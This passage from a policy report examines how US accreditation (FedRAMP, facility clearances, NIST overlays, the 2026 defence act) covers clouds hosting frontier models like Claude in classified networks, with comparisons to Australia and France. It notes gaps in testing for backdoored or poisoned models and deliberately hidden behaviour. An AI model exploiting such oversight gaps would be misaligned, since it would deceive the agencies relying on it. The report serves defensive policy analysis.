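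Both audits examined whether officials followed the accreditation process, not whether the clouds could resist an attack. They also predate the deployment of frontier models on classified networks. No comparable public audit covers a classified region that hosts such a model, though inspectors general may have written classified ones.

### Claude's approvals and the case for separate testing

Claude had passed more government checks than most AI models when the Pentagon turned against its developer, Anthropic. Agencies could use it through cloud services with FedRAMP High authorisation, and Anthropic held a top secret facility clearance. A facility clearance is an approval of a company, based on its ownership, foreign ties, senior managers and ability to protect classified information.

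FedRAMP High concerns the service and the infrastructure under it, and a facility clearance concerns the company. The Pentagon later objected to Anthropic's influence over future versions of Claude, and neither approval had measured that influence.

There is a good argument for having accreditation cover the infrastructure while other bodies test the models. Checking whether a data centre controls access to its servers takes different skills from finding a backdoor in a language model, and an assessor who tried to do both might do the second badly. One certified cloud can also host dozens of models, and reassessing the building whenever one of them changed would be wasteful.

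The argument works only if someone else tests the models and the authorising official sees the results. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested Claude Gov. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

Civilian agencies are responsible for much of the testing themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in 2025, requires agencies to test AI before they use it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. It does not apply to national security systems. The requirement also depends on how an agency uses AI, so one that only summarises documents with a chatbot may not have to do these tests.

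These bodies mostly test whether a model performs well and whether its known risks are acceptable. Such tests can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. Graves noted that nobody is clearly responsible for rechecking a model already in use.

FedRAMP certification and model testing are also poorly connected. Certification does not depend on any test of the model, and it does not show whether such a test took place. An authorising official who wants that information has to know to ask for it. Keeping testing separate is sound in principle, but at present an agency could buy a certified AI service that nobody in government has tested for its intended work.

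### Adapting the controls to AI

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares the main security standards with the needs of AI data centres. It concludes that the standards work well for the systems they were written for, but that none was designed for training frontier models.

One gap it identifies is that the standards do not define model weights or checkpoints as critical data. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training so that training can resume after a failure. Checkpoints are portable, and altering one may affect everything the developer trains from it. Other gaps are physical. The chips in a training cluster exchange too much data for the usual network inspection tools to keep up.

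The analysis covers data centres that a single company owns and uses to train models. A classified region has several tenants and mostly runs finished models, so not every gap applies there. Standards for classified sites also deal with stray electronic signals that a spy could pick up, which commercial standards rarely do. But the gaps in protecting model weights and management systems apply in both settings.

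The foundation recommends keeping SP 800-53 and adding an overlay, which is a set of instructions for applying existing controls to a particular kind of system. NIST is already writing some. NIST (2026) published an outline in January that shows how this could work:

| Existing control | What the outline adds for AI |
|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Limits on what models and agents can reach, as well as people |
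| Impact analysis (CM-4) | A check on whether a small change in settings alters the model's behaviour |
| Quality metrics (SA-15(1)) | Standards that a model should meet before deployment, including resistance to known attacks |
| Preventing data theft (SC-7(10)) | Tests of whether an attacker can draw training data out of the model |
| System monitoring (SI-4(2)) | Automatic detection of attempts to poison or mislead the model |

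The third row would come closest to filling the gap in FedRAMP's rules, because a model that failed would not go into use. NIST also proposes to include SR-4, a control on recording where components come from. None of FedRAMP's 46 indicators links to it.

But the outline deals only with predictive AI, and its two examples are a system that predicts when equipment will fail and one that screens job applications. The volume on generative AI, which includes chatbots, comes next, and the one on agents comes last. The outline also assumes a system of moderate impact, so an intelligence agency would have to work out for itself what stronger version a top secret system needs.

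The work is behind schedule too. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In October it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project page still listed only a concept paper and the January outline. Even the finished overlays will be optional, as NIST says organisations can adopt "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

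### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

Congress has gone further than NIST, at least on paper. Its defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has several sections on AI security.

| Section | What it requires | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A Pentagon-wide policy on AI security, including model tampering and standards for testing | Policy by mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress by 31 August |
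| 1513 | Security requirements for companies that develop, store or host the Pentagon's AI | No deadline for the requirements. A progress report by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A Pentagon team to set standards for AI models and assess them | Major systems assessed by 2028, and the team ends by 2030 |
| 6601 | NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states | Not stated in the Congressional Research Service's summary |
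| 6603 | Standards for testing AI models that intelligence agencies use, including in classified settings | Not stated in the Congressional Research Service's summary |

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the most relevant provision to a shared cloud. It covers insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and names model weights among the things to protect. It applies to companies that host a model as well as those that develop it, so it could give AWS or Microsoft specific duties to secure Claude or ChatGPT. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems.

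It also tells the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. This is reasonable, but it gives officials legal grounds for weakening the requirements. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* notes that the Pentagon's general cybersecurity rules for contractors began with a similar provision in the act for 2020 and took years to finish.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) sets firmer deadlines. It requires standards for testing and monitoring AI systems "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which is close to what this report calls model integrity. All the 2026 deadlines have now passed. In July, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won’t stop bullets* pointed out that the first progress report was past its deadline. The Pentagon does not appear to have published that report, the policy or the August review,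 though it may have sent them to Congress privately.

The assessment team under Section 1533 could do the model testing that accreditation leaves out. Its standards are to cover performance, security and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But if it finishes assessing major systems in 2028, many of the models now on classified networks will have been replaced several times by then. Lawfare also warns that the Pentagon's emphasis on speed could lead the team to focus less on safety than the law suggests.

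The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but it also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

### Contract terms and outside auditors

GSA has used its buying power to set some rules of its own through new contract terms for AI, which took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that companies and other groups that had commented on the draft welcomed the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. A contract gives an agency a remedy if a supplier breaks its promises, but the agency can use it only if it finds out about the breach.

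Outside auditors might help with that. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six AI companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

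The auditors would therefore start before the standards exist. The companies will also hire the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in FedRAMP. Amazon and Microsoft, which run much of the government's classified cloud, are not among the six companies. An audit of Anthropic might examine how it trains and signs Claude, but would not normally cover the Amazon staff who install the model in a secret region. An agency would need evidence from both companies, but the accord provides for evidence only from Anthropic.

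### How Australia and France compare

Australia's scheme resembles the American one. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, endorses assessors, who check cloud services against the government's Information Security Manual. The cloud company usually hires the assessor. The assessor writes a report but does not approve the service, and each agency reads the report and decides for itself whether to use the service.

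The Australian manual addresses AI more directly than FedRAMP's indicators do. It tells organisations that build applications on large language models to deal with the ten main risks listed by OWASP, a security non-profit. The 2025 list includes poisoned models and agents with too much power. Assessors must therefore at least raise the subject, but the manual does not prescribe a test that would find a backdoor.

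France concentrates on the risk that a foreign government could use its own laws to demand data stored in the cloud, which American agencies seldom face with American providers. To earn France's SecNumCloud qualification, a cloud company must have its headquarters in the European Union, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each or 39% together. The company's own staff must also control the service.

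These rules limit who can give orders to the cloud operator, but they do less to limit who writes its code. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence firm Thales, earned the qualification in December 2025 for a cloud that runs on Google's software. French staff operate the cloud and check the updates, but Google's engineers still write them.
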